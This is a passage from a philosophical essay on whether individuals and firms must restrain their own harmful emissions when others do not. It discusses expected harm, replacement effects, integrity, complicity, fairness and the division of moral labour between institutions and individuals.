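These figures depend heavily on assumptions. The central rate is for a world that warms by 4.1°C by 2100. If emissions fall fast enough to limit warming to 2.4°C, the rate drops by more than half, because extra warmth kills fewer people in a cooler world. Bressler counts only deaths from temperature up to 2100, so later deaths and those from floods, famines and wars would add to the total. His high estimate is three times the central one. His low estimate is below zero, which would mean that extra emissions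 save lives on balance, presumably through milder winters.

Other estimates vary as widely. Bressler's model projects 83 million deaths from climate change by 2100, whereas *Quantifying Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Human Deaths to Guide Energy Policy* reports a prediction averaging 10 million extra deaths a year for about a century. In *How much harm does each of us do?*, Broome very tentatively estimates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world responds very weakly to climate change, and by about half a year if the response is moderately strong.

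### Broome against the deniers

John Broome calls philosophers who say that one person's emissions do no harm "individual denialists". In 2012, in a passage that Vance quotes, he wrote that "every bit of emission that you do cause is harmful". *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024* (Broome 2024) summarises his later, more careful position that each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do *expected* harm.

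The later argument relies on the instability of the atmosphere. Small disturbances grow, so a Sunday drive today can change where and when storms strike decades from now, harming some people who would otherwise have escaped and sparing others. Nobody can trace these effects or tell whether a given drive does more harm than good. But carbon dioxide warms the planet, and a warmer planet has more dangerous weather, so harm is more likely. If Broome is right, Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong are wrong to compare climate damage to the sliminess of oil, because the damage reaches people through particular storms and heatwaves that one person's emissions can change.

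*Against Broome's "Against Denialism"* objects that the argument proves too much and fits badly with Broome's defence of carbon offsetting. Shaking out a towel also disturbs the air, and might also move a storm. Paying for a tonne of carbon to be removed elsewhere doesn't put the storms back where they would have been, so an offset may protect some people while others still suffer from the drive. Both points weaken claims about actual harm more than the claim about expected harm, because shaking a towel is as likely to prevent a storm as to cause one, and an offset that works cancels the drive's expected harm.

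In *How would we know if we made a climate difference?*, Mintz-Woo (2019) asks what grounds there are for claiming that an individual's emissions do no harm. If the climate is too complicated for anyone to trace a death to one car, it is also too complicated for anyone to show that the car was harmless.

### When small harms are enough

A Sunday drive may not be wrong even if its expected harm is greater than zero. Cullity compares the drive to making noise. Noisier places have more violence, so anyone who makes a noise slightly raises the chance of an assault, yet we don't think people act wrongly whenever they could have been quieter. He thinks the case against emissions is stronger, because the expected harm is larger, avoiding it takes only a modest sacrifice, and the injury doesn't depend on another person's violence. But he doubts that anyone knows how to weigh these factors precisely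 enough to decide whether they make the emissions wrong.

Harms and benefits are easier to weigh when the activity has little value. *Don't Join the Joyride* (Skjerve and Lavik 2019) defends a duty not to drive fuel-hungry cars purely for fun. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong had objected that a duty to avoid every tiny harm would require us to give up cooked food and warm water. Skjerve and Lavik answer that we should balance harms against benefits. It is wrong to pinch somebody's finger for no reason, even though the pain lasts only a second. Cooking matters a great deal to the cook, whereas a joyrider could take a walk or drive an electric car.

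They also point out that the climate has many thresholds. The rise in sea level that makes a Pacific island uninhabitable differs from the rise that floods Miami, and droughts have different thresholds in different regions. The T-shirt example is therefore a poor guide to emissions, because Richard's customer knows that sales are not close to the single threshold that matters, while no driver can know that the atmosphere is far from all of its thresholds.

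Bressler's central estimate values the total damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $258, or about $2.30 for a gallon of petrol. Many people would pay that for an afternoon's drive, so the drive may do more good than harm overall, though the harm falls on strangers. Cullity cites a price of $550 to offset 25 tonnes, or about 20 cents a gallon. If such offsets work as their sellers promise, the driver can still enjoy the drive and cancel its expected harm at that price. It is then hard to justify not paying on the ground that the harm is small, since the offset costs much less than the value of the damage.

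The risk is harder to dismiss over a lifetime. At Bressler's central rate, taking a drive every week for fifty years and burning a gallon each time carries about a 1 in 190 chance of killing someone. Few people would accept those odds for a hobby if they knew who the victim might be.

### If I don't, someone else will

So far the argument has mostly assumed that when one agent holds back, nobody else does more. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams described a case where that assumption fails. George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, a young family and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the post will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will work on them with more zeal. If all that matters is slowing the weapons'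 development, George should take the job. Williams thought this reasoning left out George's integrity.

Glover discussed the same excuse as given by George, a scientist who works on weapons because an equally competent colleague would do the work if he didn't. Glover distinguished this excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. George's contribution could be large, since he might make an important discovery, but the excuse concerns how much it would differ from his replacement's. Glover accepted that the excuse could be right about an act's direct results, but thought that side effects, such as the influence on other people, could still count against the act.

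An agent who gives up a dangerous activity lowers the total risk only if the people who take it up add less danger than the agent removed. Suppose the agent's activity created one unit of danger, others take up a fraction *f* of it, and the activity is *k* times as dangerous when they do it. The risk then changes by *f* × *k* − 1, so it falls only if *f* × *k* is below 1.

Suppose, using invented figures, that others take up 60 per cent of the activity, so *f* is 0.6. If they are one and a half times as dangerous as the agent, *f* × *k* is 0.9, and stopping still lowers the risk by a tenth of what the agent had been adding. If they are twice as dangerous, *f* × *k* is 1.2, and stopping raises the risk by a fifth of that amount. George's refusal clearly fails the test, because someone is certain to fill the post and will do more dangerous work in it. A polluter therefore can't show that its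 restraint is useless just by pointing out that others will replace *some* of what it gives up. Unless those others are more dangerous, they would have to replace all of it.

In an ordinary market, other people usually offset only part of one person's restraint. In the chicken estimate, a million purchases add fewer than a million birds mainly because prices rise and other customers buy less. When people stop buying chicken, prices fall and others make up about 24 per cent of the drop, so *f* is 0.24. With *k* at 1, giving up chicken keeps about three-quarters of its effect. On land open to all, by contrast, if neighbours add a sheep for every one a herder removes, *f* is 1 and her restraint achieves nothing.

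### What the test leaves out

The test ignores timing. Suppose a firm's rivals would eventually replace everything it stopped doing, but would need two years to build the capacity, and binding rules will arrive in five. Nobody fills the gap for the first two years, so *f* averages 0.6 over the five years instead of 1. Delay can also help if people use the time to make the activity safer or to pass the rules sooner.

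It also leaves out the agent's influence on others. In the invented example where stopping raises the risk by a fifth, stopping would instead lower the risk if it persuaded others to reduce the danger they create by more than that fifth. But an agent that leaves an industry may also lose influence over how the industry behaves.

Multiplying the average values of *f* and *k* can mislead an agent who is uncertain about both. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely. In one, only cautious rivals step in, with *f* at 0.2 and *k* at 1. In the other, reckless rivals step in, with *f* at 1 and *k* at 2. The averages are 0.6 and 1.5, and their product, 0.9, seems to favour stopping. But *f* × *k* is 0.2 in the first scenario and 2 in the second, an average of 1.1, so stopping raises the expected risk. An agent should therefore calculate *f* × *k* for each scenario before averaging.

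The test gives every unit of danger equal weight, which is wrong near a threshold. It also measures only outcomes, so it can't show whether an agent who joins a harmful activity becomes complicit in it.

### How much depends on size

The larger an agent's contribution to a risk, the surer the agent can be that restraint would make a difference. By Bressler's central estimate, an average American coal power station causes about 3,100 times as many deaths in one year as an average American's emissions cause in a lifetime. Its owner can conclude that closing it would matter without relying on an argument about small chances, provided that other stations don't burn more coal instead.

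A small agent's effect is usually invisible and uncertain, but on average it is about as large per tonne emitted as the power station's. Giving up a tonne may also be no harder for a driver than for a power company. Being small therefore doesn't make premise 2 true, but it does weaken the agent's reason for restraint, so a modest burden can outweigh it.

Whether others replace an agent that holds back depends more on how easily they can step in than on the agent's size. Neighbours can replace a small herder, and rivals with spare wells can replace a large oil exporter. A firm with scarce skills or equipment is harder to replace, as is a power station in a region with no spare capacity. A large agent can't use premise 2 as an excuse unless it has evidence that others would fill the gap with something at least as dangerous.

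## What fairness and integrity require when others do not hold back

Suppose premise 2 is true of an agent because rivals would replace everything it gave up. If premise 3 is also true, and reducing the risk is the only reason for restraint, the agent has no reason to hold back. Yet most of us judge that a thrower in Johnson's pebble case should hold back anyway. Philosophers who reject premise 3 have tried to explain such judgements by appealing to the agent's integrity, complicity in what the group does, or a duty to take precautions.

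These explanations may support a duty of restraint or only a reason for it. A reason counts in favour of restraint, but other considerations, such as the need to earn a living, can outweigh it. A duty is something others can demand, and someone who neglects it without an excuse does wrong. Philosophers call a duty *prima facie* if it holds unless something weightier overrides it.

### Living by the rules one campaigns for

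Marion Hourdequin agrees with Johnson and Sinnott-Armstrong that people must work for a political solution to climate change. *Climate Change, Moral Integrity, and Obligations to Reduce Individual Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Hedberg 2018) discusses a 2010 article in which she argues that a person of integrity who is committed to that goal will also cut her own emissions, and will generally avoid frivolous ones. Integrity here means that a person's commitments are central to who she is and are consistent across her public and private life. Hedberg illustrates its opposite, hypocrisy, with a politician who campaigns against world hunger but never gives to charity, and a plantation owner who calls for abolition but keeps slaves.

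Hedberg argues that people have a prima facie obligation to work towards a collective solution, and that they ought to live with integrity. They therefore have a prima facie obligation to cut their own emissions, unless they are already doing all that anyone could reasonably expect of them. The exception covers people who need their emissions to survive, and activists who put all their energy into politics. Unlike a joyrider, Al Gore could justify his emissions when he flew around the country to give talks about the climate, because the flights were part of the campaign.

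This argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on one person's emissions doing any harm. Hedberg supports it with a case from the philosopher Thomas Hill, in which an old woman in Nazi Germany speaks out against laws that persecute Jews. Her neighbours think she is a crank, and she can't expect to change anything. We still admire her, and Hedberg thinks integrity explains why. But our admiration shows only that she had a good reason to protest. Few of us would say that she would have done wrong by staying silent, given the harassment she faced.

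The examples of hypocrisy are also less helpful than they look, because each includes a separate reason to change one's private conduct. A slave owner wrongs the slaves whatever he says in public, and a donation to charity feeds somebody. The dispute about emissions is over whether there is any such reason. Sinnott-Armstrong's fuel tax is a closer comparison. A driver who campaigns for a higher tax would be inconsistent if she evaded it once it passed, but not if she declined to pay it early. The firm that campaigns for a fine while it discharges waste can defend itself in the same way if it objects to the total amount of waste, but not if it tells the public that every discharge is wrong, since that includes its own.

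In *The Possibility of a Joint Communiqué* (2011), a reply to Hourdequin, Johnson concedes that people ought to reduce their emissions. But he thinks they owe only limited reductions, which should serve their primary obligation to organise schemes that bind everyone. Hourdequin answers in *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility* (2011) that people also communicate through restraint. Collective problems are much easier to solve among people who trust one another to reciprocate, so she thinks we need norms of restraint and should follow them.

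Her evidence includes a study of hybrid car buyers, which Miller (2016) describes in *Individual Responsibility for Environmental Degradation*. The buyers rarely worked out how long the fuel savings would take to cover the higher price. They wanted to express a commitment to the environment and to talk about their choice with others. The study is good evidence that the buyers meant to send a message, but weaker evidence that the message persuaded anyone.

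The dispute is now largely about effects again, though on other people rather than on the atmosphere. In an article on climate leadership in the *Journal of Social Philosophy*, Steel and colleagues (2024) argue that there is an obligation to lead by cutting emissions unilaterally only if there is a plausible way for this to make sufficient cuts by others more likely. Someone whose restraint nobody notices would then have no such obligation. Integrity doesn't require that person to make large sacrifices alone, but it still gives her a reason to avoid pointless waste, because it is hard to take a danger seriously while adding to it for no good purpose.

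### Complicity

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz asks how people can be accountable for harms that would have happened without them. His best-known case is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made much difference to the destruction. Kutz still holds each airman accountable, because each intended to play a part in the raid. He calls this a participatory intention. In *Marginal participation, complicity, and agnotology* (2017), Hormio lists some of Kutz's everyday examples, such as buying a table made of rainforest timber or owning shares in a company that does business in a repressive country.

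Drivers on a motorway lack the participatory intention that bomber crews clearly have, because they have no common project and none of them is trying to warm the planet. Hormio suggests that consumers and polluters instead have a "quasi-participatory intention", which connects them to the harm more loosely than membership connects employees to what their company does. The five firms on the lake would be more clearly complicit if they ran a trade association to defeat the fine than if each just discharged its own waste.

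Even clear complicity doesn't always deserve blame. Hormio treats it as a form of liability that may call for blame, partial blame or only regret. Someone who drives to work because there is no bus might owe some support for public transport without having done wrong by driving. Complicity is therefore a reason to withdraw from a harmful practice, and sometimes to make amends, but people have a duty to withdraw only when they can do so reasonably easily.

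Hormio defends a duty of restraint for individuals, but she bases it on risk, which returns us to premise 2. She argues that relatively wealthy people should avoid luxury emissions that raise the risk of serious harm to others, as long as they can do so without significant sacrifice. She thinks the responsibility to push organisations to act is more important, and that it is greatest for people in key positions within them.

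### Precautions against a harm one would help to cause

Herders on a crowded pasture are not part of a joint project either. Kahn (2014), in *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*, points out that none of them intends to ruin the pasture, breaks an established norm or belongs to a group with a shared goal. She calls the ruin "essentially aggregative" because it comes from many acts, none of which would cause it without the others. But people do cause it, so Kahn thinks the duty not to harm others applies, in addition to Johnson's duty to promote the common good. This allows us to ask more of the herders than of bystanders. It also gives a reason to act to people who think our only duty to strangers is not to harm them.

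Kahn doesn't conclude that the herders must stop grazing. A ban on contributing to any aggregative harm would paralyse people, since much of what we do contributes a little to some harm. We have to weigh the burden of abstaining against the consequences of contributing, and consider whether there are moral reasons to carry on. Kahn's herders have no other income, so giving up their sheep would be as bad for them as the ruin of the pasture. Kahn thinks people probably have an obligation to abstain if abstaining isn't too burdensome, there is no moral reason to carry on, the harm is serious and each contribution makes it worse. A joyride meets the first three conditions, and it meets the fourth, at least on average, if Broome is right about expected harm.

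Herders who are permitted to keep grazing must still take reasonable precautions, just as someone who puts on a firework display must. Kahn argues that the best precaution is to organise an agreement, which needs only a critical mass of herders, whereas voluntary cuts need nearly all of them. An agreement can also settle whether large families may keep more sheep and whether herders who could earn a living another way should keep fewer. Kahn considers restraint a good precaution when it is part of an attempt to build a norm, for instance when a herder explains it to the neighbours and shows disapproval of those who don't follow.

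This is an argument for a duty and not just a reason, but mainly for a duty to seek rules, so it supports step 5 of the deferral argument more than it undermines step 4. Kahn leaves room for one exception. If only those who take more than a sustainable share contribute to the ruin, herders who fail to get an agreement must cut back to a sustainable level.

The duty also depends on effects more than it first appears to, because a precaution is pointless if it doesn't reduce the risk. Kahn recognises that one organiser in a large and apathetic population may achieve nothing. She answers with Kagan's argument about small chances and with the philosopher Christopher Woodard's view that we can have a reason to play our part in a valuable pattern of action even if others are unlikely to play theirs. Woodard's view is a real alternative to premise 3. But voluntary restraint by everyone would also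 be a valuable pattern, so if his view supports a lone organiser, it also supports a lone herder who cuts back. It gives each of them a reason to act, but little guidance on how much to sacrifice.

### Hobbes on acting without security

People often justify their lack of restraint by saying that nobody else is holding back, so restraint would only leave them exposed. Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version of this excuse in *Leviathan* (1651). His "laws of nature" are rules for survival that people can discover by reason, such as seeking peace and keeping agreements. They always bind *in foro interno*, in the conscience, so everyone must want them to take effect. They bind *in foro externo*, in outward acts, only when people have enough security that others will observe them too. Someone who kept every promise where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others" and bring about his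 own ruin. But Hobbes held that anyone who has enough security and still breaks the rules is seeking war.

Hobbes's excuse is narrower than the deferral argument because it covers only people who would be ruined by acting alone. Whether a firm would be ruined by losing 2 million a year to fit a filter alone depends on its size. Being bound in conscience also has practical consequences. Hobbes's first law requires people to seek peace as far as they have hope of getting it, and his second requires them to give up some of their freedom if others will do the same. A firm that pleads insecurity while lobbying against the fine fails to do this, because the fine would provide the security it says it lacks.

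The excuse is also stronger against rivals than against third parties. Hobbes's people threaten one another, so each has reason to ask for guarantees before giving anything up, but a town downstream of the lake threatens nobody. If four firms refuse to fit filters, the fifth has a complaint against those four but not against the town.

Another problem arises when everyone makes their restraint conditional on everyone else's. Schwenkenbecher (2019), in *Collective Moral Obligations*, imagines two hikers who find a third trapped under a tree that neither can lift alone. If each thinks "I must help if the other helps", each can wait for the other, and both can walk away without breaking that conditional duty. Schwenkenbecher thinks they should start from what they can achieve together and then each do their part. We would expect each hiker to offer help at once and to urge on a reluctant companion,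 rather than treat the companion's reluctance as fixed.

Her proposal suits the assurance game, but it is less useful against a rival who has refused for years, because a hiker who tries to move the tree alone frees nobody. The excuse that others won't reciprocate is therefore much better once an agent has tried to get them to cooperate.

### Drowning children and absent rescuers

Suppose that Jane and John come across two drowning children, and each could save one with little sacrifice. John refuses. Does Jane have to save both? Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, treats beneficence, the duty to help others, as a shared project. Under his "compliance condition", the duty must not demand more of a person because others fail to do their part. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, reports that Murphy accepts the implication that Jane has to save only one child.

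Most people find this very hard to believe. The other child's need is just as great after John has left, and Jane can still meet it easily. Garrett Cullity, Anja Karnein and Zofia Stemplowska have each defended a duty to take up the slack, which means doing some of what others ought to have done. Karnein treats what Jane owes the child as a separate question from what she and John owe each other.

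Horton agrees that Jane must save the second child, but doesn't dismiss Murphy's worry. Murphy argued that a principle requiring everybody to take up slack isn't unfair in the usual sense, because it treats everybody alike. Horton replies with the example of a prison warden who promises extra rations for a month's extra work, then demands a second month before he will hand them over. The warden is unfair to every prisoner, even if he treats them all this way. Likewise, it is unfair that Jane has to do John's share, but this unfairness matters far less than a life. Unfairness might be decisive if she had to make large sacrifices to cover for many people who gave nothing.

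Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, blames the unfairness on the people who default. If John walks away, he wrongs both the child he should have saved and Jane, who has to do his work. Finley compares this to Italy's position after a ship carrying migrants sank off Lampedusa in 2013, killing more than 300 people. Italy ran a naval rescue programme and then asked the rest of the European Union to share the burden. If its partners failed to help, Italy would have a complaint against them, but the people in the water would still be just as entitled to rescue.

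He also considers a defaulter who claims to have made no difference. Six children are drowning, and three swimmers can each save two easily and three at most. One swimmer saves three while Smith and Jones do nothing. Jones says that if he alone had joined in, the two active swimmers would have had to save three each, so his absence did not add to the first swimmer's work. Smith can say the same. Finley replies that both contributed to the extra burden, even though neither could have removed it alone. Their excuse is a version of the inefficacy claim, and it is especially weak because either could have saved three more children.

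One can accept a duty to take up slack and still limit it. In another of Finley's cases, three children are drowning, and the stronger of two swimmers should save two of them but does nothing. The weaker swimmer manages, with great effort, to save two. She hasn't wronged the third child, because she has done all that anyone could reasonably ask. Finley is inclined to follow Karnein in thinking that the unfairness doesn't reduce her duty but may affect what the stronger swimmer owes her in compensation. Horton would let the unfairness reduce the duty when the costs are high. Both views require Jane to save the second child, but both also limit how much she must do.

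### From rescue to restraint

Unlike these rescuers, who didn't put the children in the water, a polluter helps cause the danger. Murphy limits his view to beneficence. In a passage reproduced on a web page headed *quotes deontology*, he says of constraints such as the one against killing that "we are not in it together, but each on our own". So if a firm's waste harms the town, the firm can't use Murphy's condition to excuse discharging it.

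The condition may still apply if one firm's waste does no harm by itself and a filter is best seen as a contribution to a shared clean-up. Much then depends on how we measure a fair share. If we measure it by effort, each firm's share is one filter at 3 million a year, and the others' refusal doesn't change it. Murphy measures it by how well off an agent ends up. If all five firms comply, each ends at +2. If the other four refuse, the fifth is at 0 before it spends anything, so it has lost more than full compliance would have cost it, and Murphy's condition would excuse it. That is a reasonable way to share burdens among firms that are cleaning the lake for their own benefit, but less reasonable if the benefit goes mainly to a town that never agreed to bear the consequences of their failure to comply.

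Outside such simple examples, a firm may not know what its share is. Schulz (2023), in *So What's My Part?*, compares collective duties to a birthday cake. We may know that the guests together have a claim to the whole cake without knowing how big a slice each should get. Once a group has divided up its work, a member can have a duty that would make no sense for someone acting alone. If a student society ought to hold a protest, one student may have to get the permit, even though a permit without a protest would be useless. Even without an agreed division, if a firm knows that every plausible division would require *some* cut from it, it can't use uncertainty about the exact figure to justify doing nothing.

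Fairness also gives a direct reason for restraint when others are holding back. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who restrict their liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. If four firms have agreed to fit filters and a fifth benefits from the cleaner water without fitting one, the four can object even if the fifth firm's waste does no further damage. They would have no such complaint if none of them had fitted a filter. The duty not to exploit others' restraint therefore gets stronger as more of them comply, unlike a duty to take up the slack, which demands more as more of them default.

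### What people do in games with a shared risk

We can partly learn from experiments how many others will reciprocate. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a game that Milinski and colleagues (2008) designed for groups of six. Each player started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the money paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate, and the players kept whatever they hadn't contributed. If it fell short, they risked losing all their remaining savings. An equal share of the target was €20 each. The table shows how many of the ten groups in each condition reached the target and the average savings that players could expect.

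| Chance of losing savings if the fund falls short | Savings if everyone gives €20 | Average savings if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |

We can learn little about people's willingness to cooperate from the failures at 10 per cent risk, because players could expect to keep more money if nobody gave anything. The 90 per cent condition is more informative. If the other five players give €20 each, the sixth keeps €20 by doing the same, but only €4 on average by giving nothing. Each player therefore had an interest in cooperating as long as the others did, as in an assurance game, but half of the groups still failed.

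According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups missed the target by a small margin, which is the worst result for the players. If a group raises €116, its members have each given about €19 and will probably lose the rest as well. Suppose one member has €20 left in the last round, the fund is €4 short, and the risk of losing everything if the target is missed is 90 per cent. She keeps €16 for certain if she pays the difference, and €2 on average if she refuses because she has already done her share. Strictly refusing to give more than her fair share would be bad for her as well as for the group.

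Players may also disagree about what is fair, particularly if some are richer than others. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023) tested whether the contributions people consider fair would be enough to reach the target in a similar game. They weren't, and poorer players contributed disproportionately. So a group may miss the target even if every member does what they sincerely think is their share.

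These results bear on Hobbes's excuse by helping us judge how much security a person has. In a small group facing a serious and obvious risk, it would be wrong to assume that nobody will cooperate without enforcement, but unwise to rely on their cooperation. We can't infer a duty from the success rates, though. If nine groups out of ten had failed at 90 per cent risk, a player would have had better reason to doubt the others, but that wouldn't have settled whether she should contribute. The game also leaves out the people with the most to complain about. Only the players could lose their savings, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on people who never had a chance to help prevent it. After each round, players also saw what everyone had given, which is impossible among billions of emitters.

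In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006), players joined one of two communities in each of 30 rounds and decided how much to contribute to a common fund. Only one community then let members pay to punish or reward each other. About a third of players chose that community at first, but by the end almost everybody had moved there and was contributing heavily.

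People's first reaction to a binding rule may therefore poorly predict whether they will accept it later. This counts against refusing to campaign for rules because they are unpopular. The players' behavior doesn't show that they felt any duty to accept sanctions, because moving also became more profitable than staying. They could also move one at a time, while the firms on the lake can get their fine only if a government imposes it on all five.

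## Dividing moral work between institutions and individuals

If a government imposed the fine on all five firms, it would also spare their managers from having to work out how much waste the lake can absorb or check whether the other firms were doing their part. Each firm could obey the law, pay its taxes and get on with its business. Philosophers call this a division of moral labour, in which institutions pursue certain moral aims so that individuals need not pursue them directly in daily life. It is probably the best defence of step 5 of the deferral argument, which holds that an agent who seeks binding rules and obeys them has done its duty. But the philosophers who developed the idea mostly had working institutions in mind, so it isn't clear how far it excuses agents where the rules are missing.

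### Why leave justice to institutions

The most influential version comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which holds that principles of social justice apply primarily to the "basic structure" of society. This is the way the major institutions, including the constitution and the tax system, distribute rights and duties and divide the gains from cooperation, according to the definition quoted in Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (3)* (2009). Hayes (2012), in *Cohen's Egalitarian Ethos*, explains that Rawls singled out these institutions because their effects are profound and present from the start of a person's life. Nobody deserves to be born rich or poor, and the basic structure largely determines how much being born rich or poor affects a person's life.

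Individuals also can't control the overall pattern that their choices produce. Even if every house sale in a town is honest and voluntary, a few families may own most of the houses after forty years while many others can't afford one. No seller would have done anything wrong, and none could have prevented this result by choosing a different buyer. A tax on inherited property might have prevented it without requiring sellers to think about the distribution of housing.

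Rawls's difference principle, which applies to the basic structure of society, allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible. People don't have to apply it to their own spending. *Institutions and Social Justice* describes his view as mostly requiring them to comply with just institutions and support them, though he added a duty to help establish them where they are missing. In a passage that Halliday (2013) quotes, Rawls warned that the principles for institutions "must not be confused with" those for individuals.

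Thomas Nagel, whom Hayes credits with the idea of a moral division of labour, explained in *Equality and Partiality* (1991) why people need one. We can see the world from an impersonal standpoint, from which everyone's life matters equally, and from a personal one, from which our own projects and the people we love matter most. Both are legitimate, but acting on them draws on the same income. A mother who gave equal weight to every child in the country would have almost nothing left for her own. If the state taxes her and pays for every child's schooling, her taxes meet much of the impersonal demand, and she can spend the rest on her own children with a clear conscience.

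In a symposium with Munoz-Dardé, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler denies that this division is an apology for economic self-interest, though people with money could easily use it as one. He sees it as a way to honour several values at once, because people who care about equality also care about their friends, families and work. A Carnegie Council review quotes his description of egalitarian liberalism as "an acknowledgment of, and a strategy for accommodating, the diversity of our values". According to the review, the strategy works when the basic structure works as it should, because people can then deal with one another knowing that the system they all uphold treats everyone fairly. A mother who evaded her taxes, or who lived where nobody collected any, would have less reason to have a clear conscience.

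### The surgeon who wants a lower tax rate

G. A. Cohen, a critic of Rawls, attacked the division of moral work with an argument about talented workers, meaning people who earn well and can produce more or less depending on the reward. In a hypothetical society that sets its tax rate to help its poorest members as much as possible, as the difference principle requires, a surgeon can choose how many days a week to work.

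| Tax rate | Days worked | Pay before tax | Tax paid | Pay she keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 | 200,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| 60% | 3 | 120,000 | 72,000 | 48,000 |
| 60% | 5 | 200,000 | 120,000 | 80,000 |

If the surgeon will cut her week to three days when the rate rises to 60 per cent, a government that wants to raise the most money for the poor has to choose 40 per cent. The resulting inequality is necessary only because she would choose to work less at the higher rate. If she still worked five days at that rate, the poor would receive 40,000 more and she would keep 80,000.

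On Hayes's account, Cohen would allow a worker extra pay if she needed it to cope with exhausting work, because equality permits compensation for a burden. But if she just wants the money, her own choice makes the inequality necessary. Cohen thinks she can't sincerely accept the difference principle and also bargain for pay that leaves the poor worse off than they need to be.

Defenders of Rawls can answer that the principle governs the tax code and not the surgeon's choices within it. Rawls wrote, in a passage that Otsuka quotes, that people may decide what work to do, and how hard, in light of the incentives society offers. Cohen took up this objection in *Where the Action Is*. His main reply, in Hayes's account, is that Rawls focused on the basic structure because it profoundly affects people's chances in life, but families and social customs do too. Either the basic structure includes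 them, and justice applies to many choices that no law dictates, or it includes only laws, and Rawls's reason for focusing on it doesn't justify leaving them out.

Scheffler's pluralism answers part of this. The surgeon might work three days because she wants to look after her father, and a theory of justice that ignored this reason would be strange. Hayes defends a similar view, drawing on the philosopher David Estlund. Even citizens with a strong sense of justice will sometimes increase inequality for good reasons, for instance when richer parents spend more on their children. But Hayes objects that Scheffler's position frees individuals from duties of justice, although Scheffler says that this was never Rawls's aim. An appeal to plural values helps defend a surgeon who wants time with her father, but does little to defend one who would happily work five days at either rate and threatens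 to cut her hours only to keep her taxes down.

In practice, the division can also help Rawls only so far, since an institution can relieve people of an aim only if it can achieve that aim while they pursue other things. The tax office can't satisfy the difference principle this way, because the surgeon's bargaining determines how much it can collect. The more an institution's success depends on how people use the freedom it leaves them, the less they can claim that the aim is the institution's responsibility alone.

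### Is the division only a tool?

Rawls's position is a form of what Farrelly (2005), in *Dualism, Incentives and the Demands of Rawlsian Justice*, calls dualism, the view that designing institutions and conducting one's own life require two fundamentally different kinds of principle. Murphy (1998), in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, defends monism, the view that the same fundamental principles apply to both. He thinks people should usually pursue justice through institutions, but only because doing so is efficient and keeps the burden on each person low. If direct action would relieve more suffering than a campaign for reform, as he thinks it often would in an unjust society, people should act directly.

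Under monism, the five firms' reason to want a law is the same as their reason to want less waste. If a firm could keep more waste out of the lake by fitting a filter than by spending the same money on lobbying, it should fit the filter. Monism doesn't determine which option would keep out more waste, so a monist who accepted premise 2 might still tell the firm to lobby.

The dispute between Murphy and the dualists matters most where institutions work well. Murphy could still ask a taxpayer in a fair society to give more if her gift would do more good than her taxes, whereas Scheffler's strategy is meant to leave her room for other values. The two sides are closer where no institution pursues the aim at all, because Murphy holds that the aim always belonged to individuals, and Scheffler's strategy depends on a working basic structure, which is missing in this case.

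According to Berkey's *Against Moderate Morality* (2012), most well-off people believe, roughly, that the deprivation of the poor ought to be remedied, "just not by me". Berkey accepts that the two halves of this belief can be consistent, since the duty might belong to governments or to the very rich. But people who hold it can overlook that naming a government as the proper agent doesn't make the government act.

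### Which duties need an institution

In *Mediating Duties* (1988), the philosopher Henry Shue starts by observing that every child has a right to food, yet no adult could owe food to every child, so somebody has to decide who feeds whom. Uncoordinated individual efforts would also achieve little, and institutions that coordinate them can do far more with the same resources. Shue therefore wants people to fulfil their duties to others through institutions. He treats these institutions as "implementers" of duties, and thinks philosophers must first explain how the underlying duties fall on individuals.

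This reasoning applies to positive duties, which require people to do or provide something. Negative duties only require people to refrain from something, which everyone can do without an institution to divide up the work. Nobody can feed every child, for example, but everyone can refrain from poisoning any of them. But Shue recognises that *protecting* people from poisoners is costly and requires institutions. A polluter therefore has a stronger case for leaving the state to inspect the lake, treat the sick and clean up old waste than for leaving it to deal with the polluter's own discharge. How much stronger depends on whether that discharge does any harm, which takes us back to premise 2.

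John Broome draws the line between governments and individuals in a similar place. In a lecture on climate change, Broome (2024) uses "public morality" for the duties of governments, "civic morality" for citizens' duties to get their government to act rightly and to support it when it does, and "private morality" for everything else. *Ethics in a Warming World*, the Kirkus Reviews review of his book *Climate Matters* (2012), quotes his claim that different principles regulate private and government morality. In his view, governments should mainly try to make the world better, while individuals should mainly observe the duty of justice not to harm others.

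Rawls assigned justice to institutions and Broome makes it a private duty, but they are writing about different parts of justice. Rawls was concerned with fair distribution, which individuals can't survey or control. Broome's private duty concerns harm, and a person can stop emitting without knowing how income is distributed. In *Do not ask for morality*, Broome adds that it is particularly wrong to harm people for our own benefit. On his view, a driver who campaigns for a carbon tax meets a civic duty but still has a private duty regarding the emissions from the drive.

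According to *Climate Matters Pro Tanto, Does It Matter All Things Considered*, Broome thinks individuals must offset their emissions to zero even if they could do more good in another way, because duties of justice nearly always take priority over duties to improve the world. Someone with £20 to spare would have to spend it on offsetting any remaining emissions before donating to a hospital, even if the hospital could do more good with it. The article disputes that justice requires this. But one can reject Broome's strict priority and still think that harming people is harder to excuse than failing to help them.

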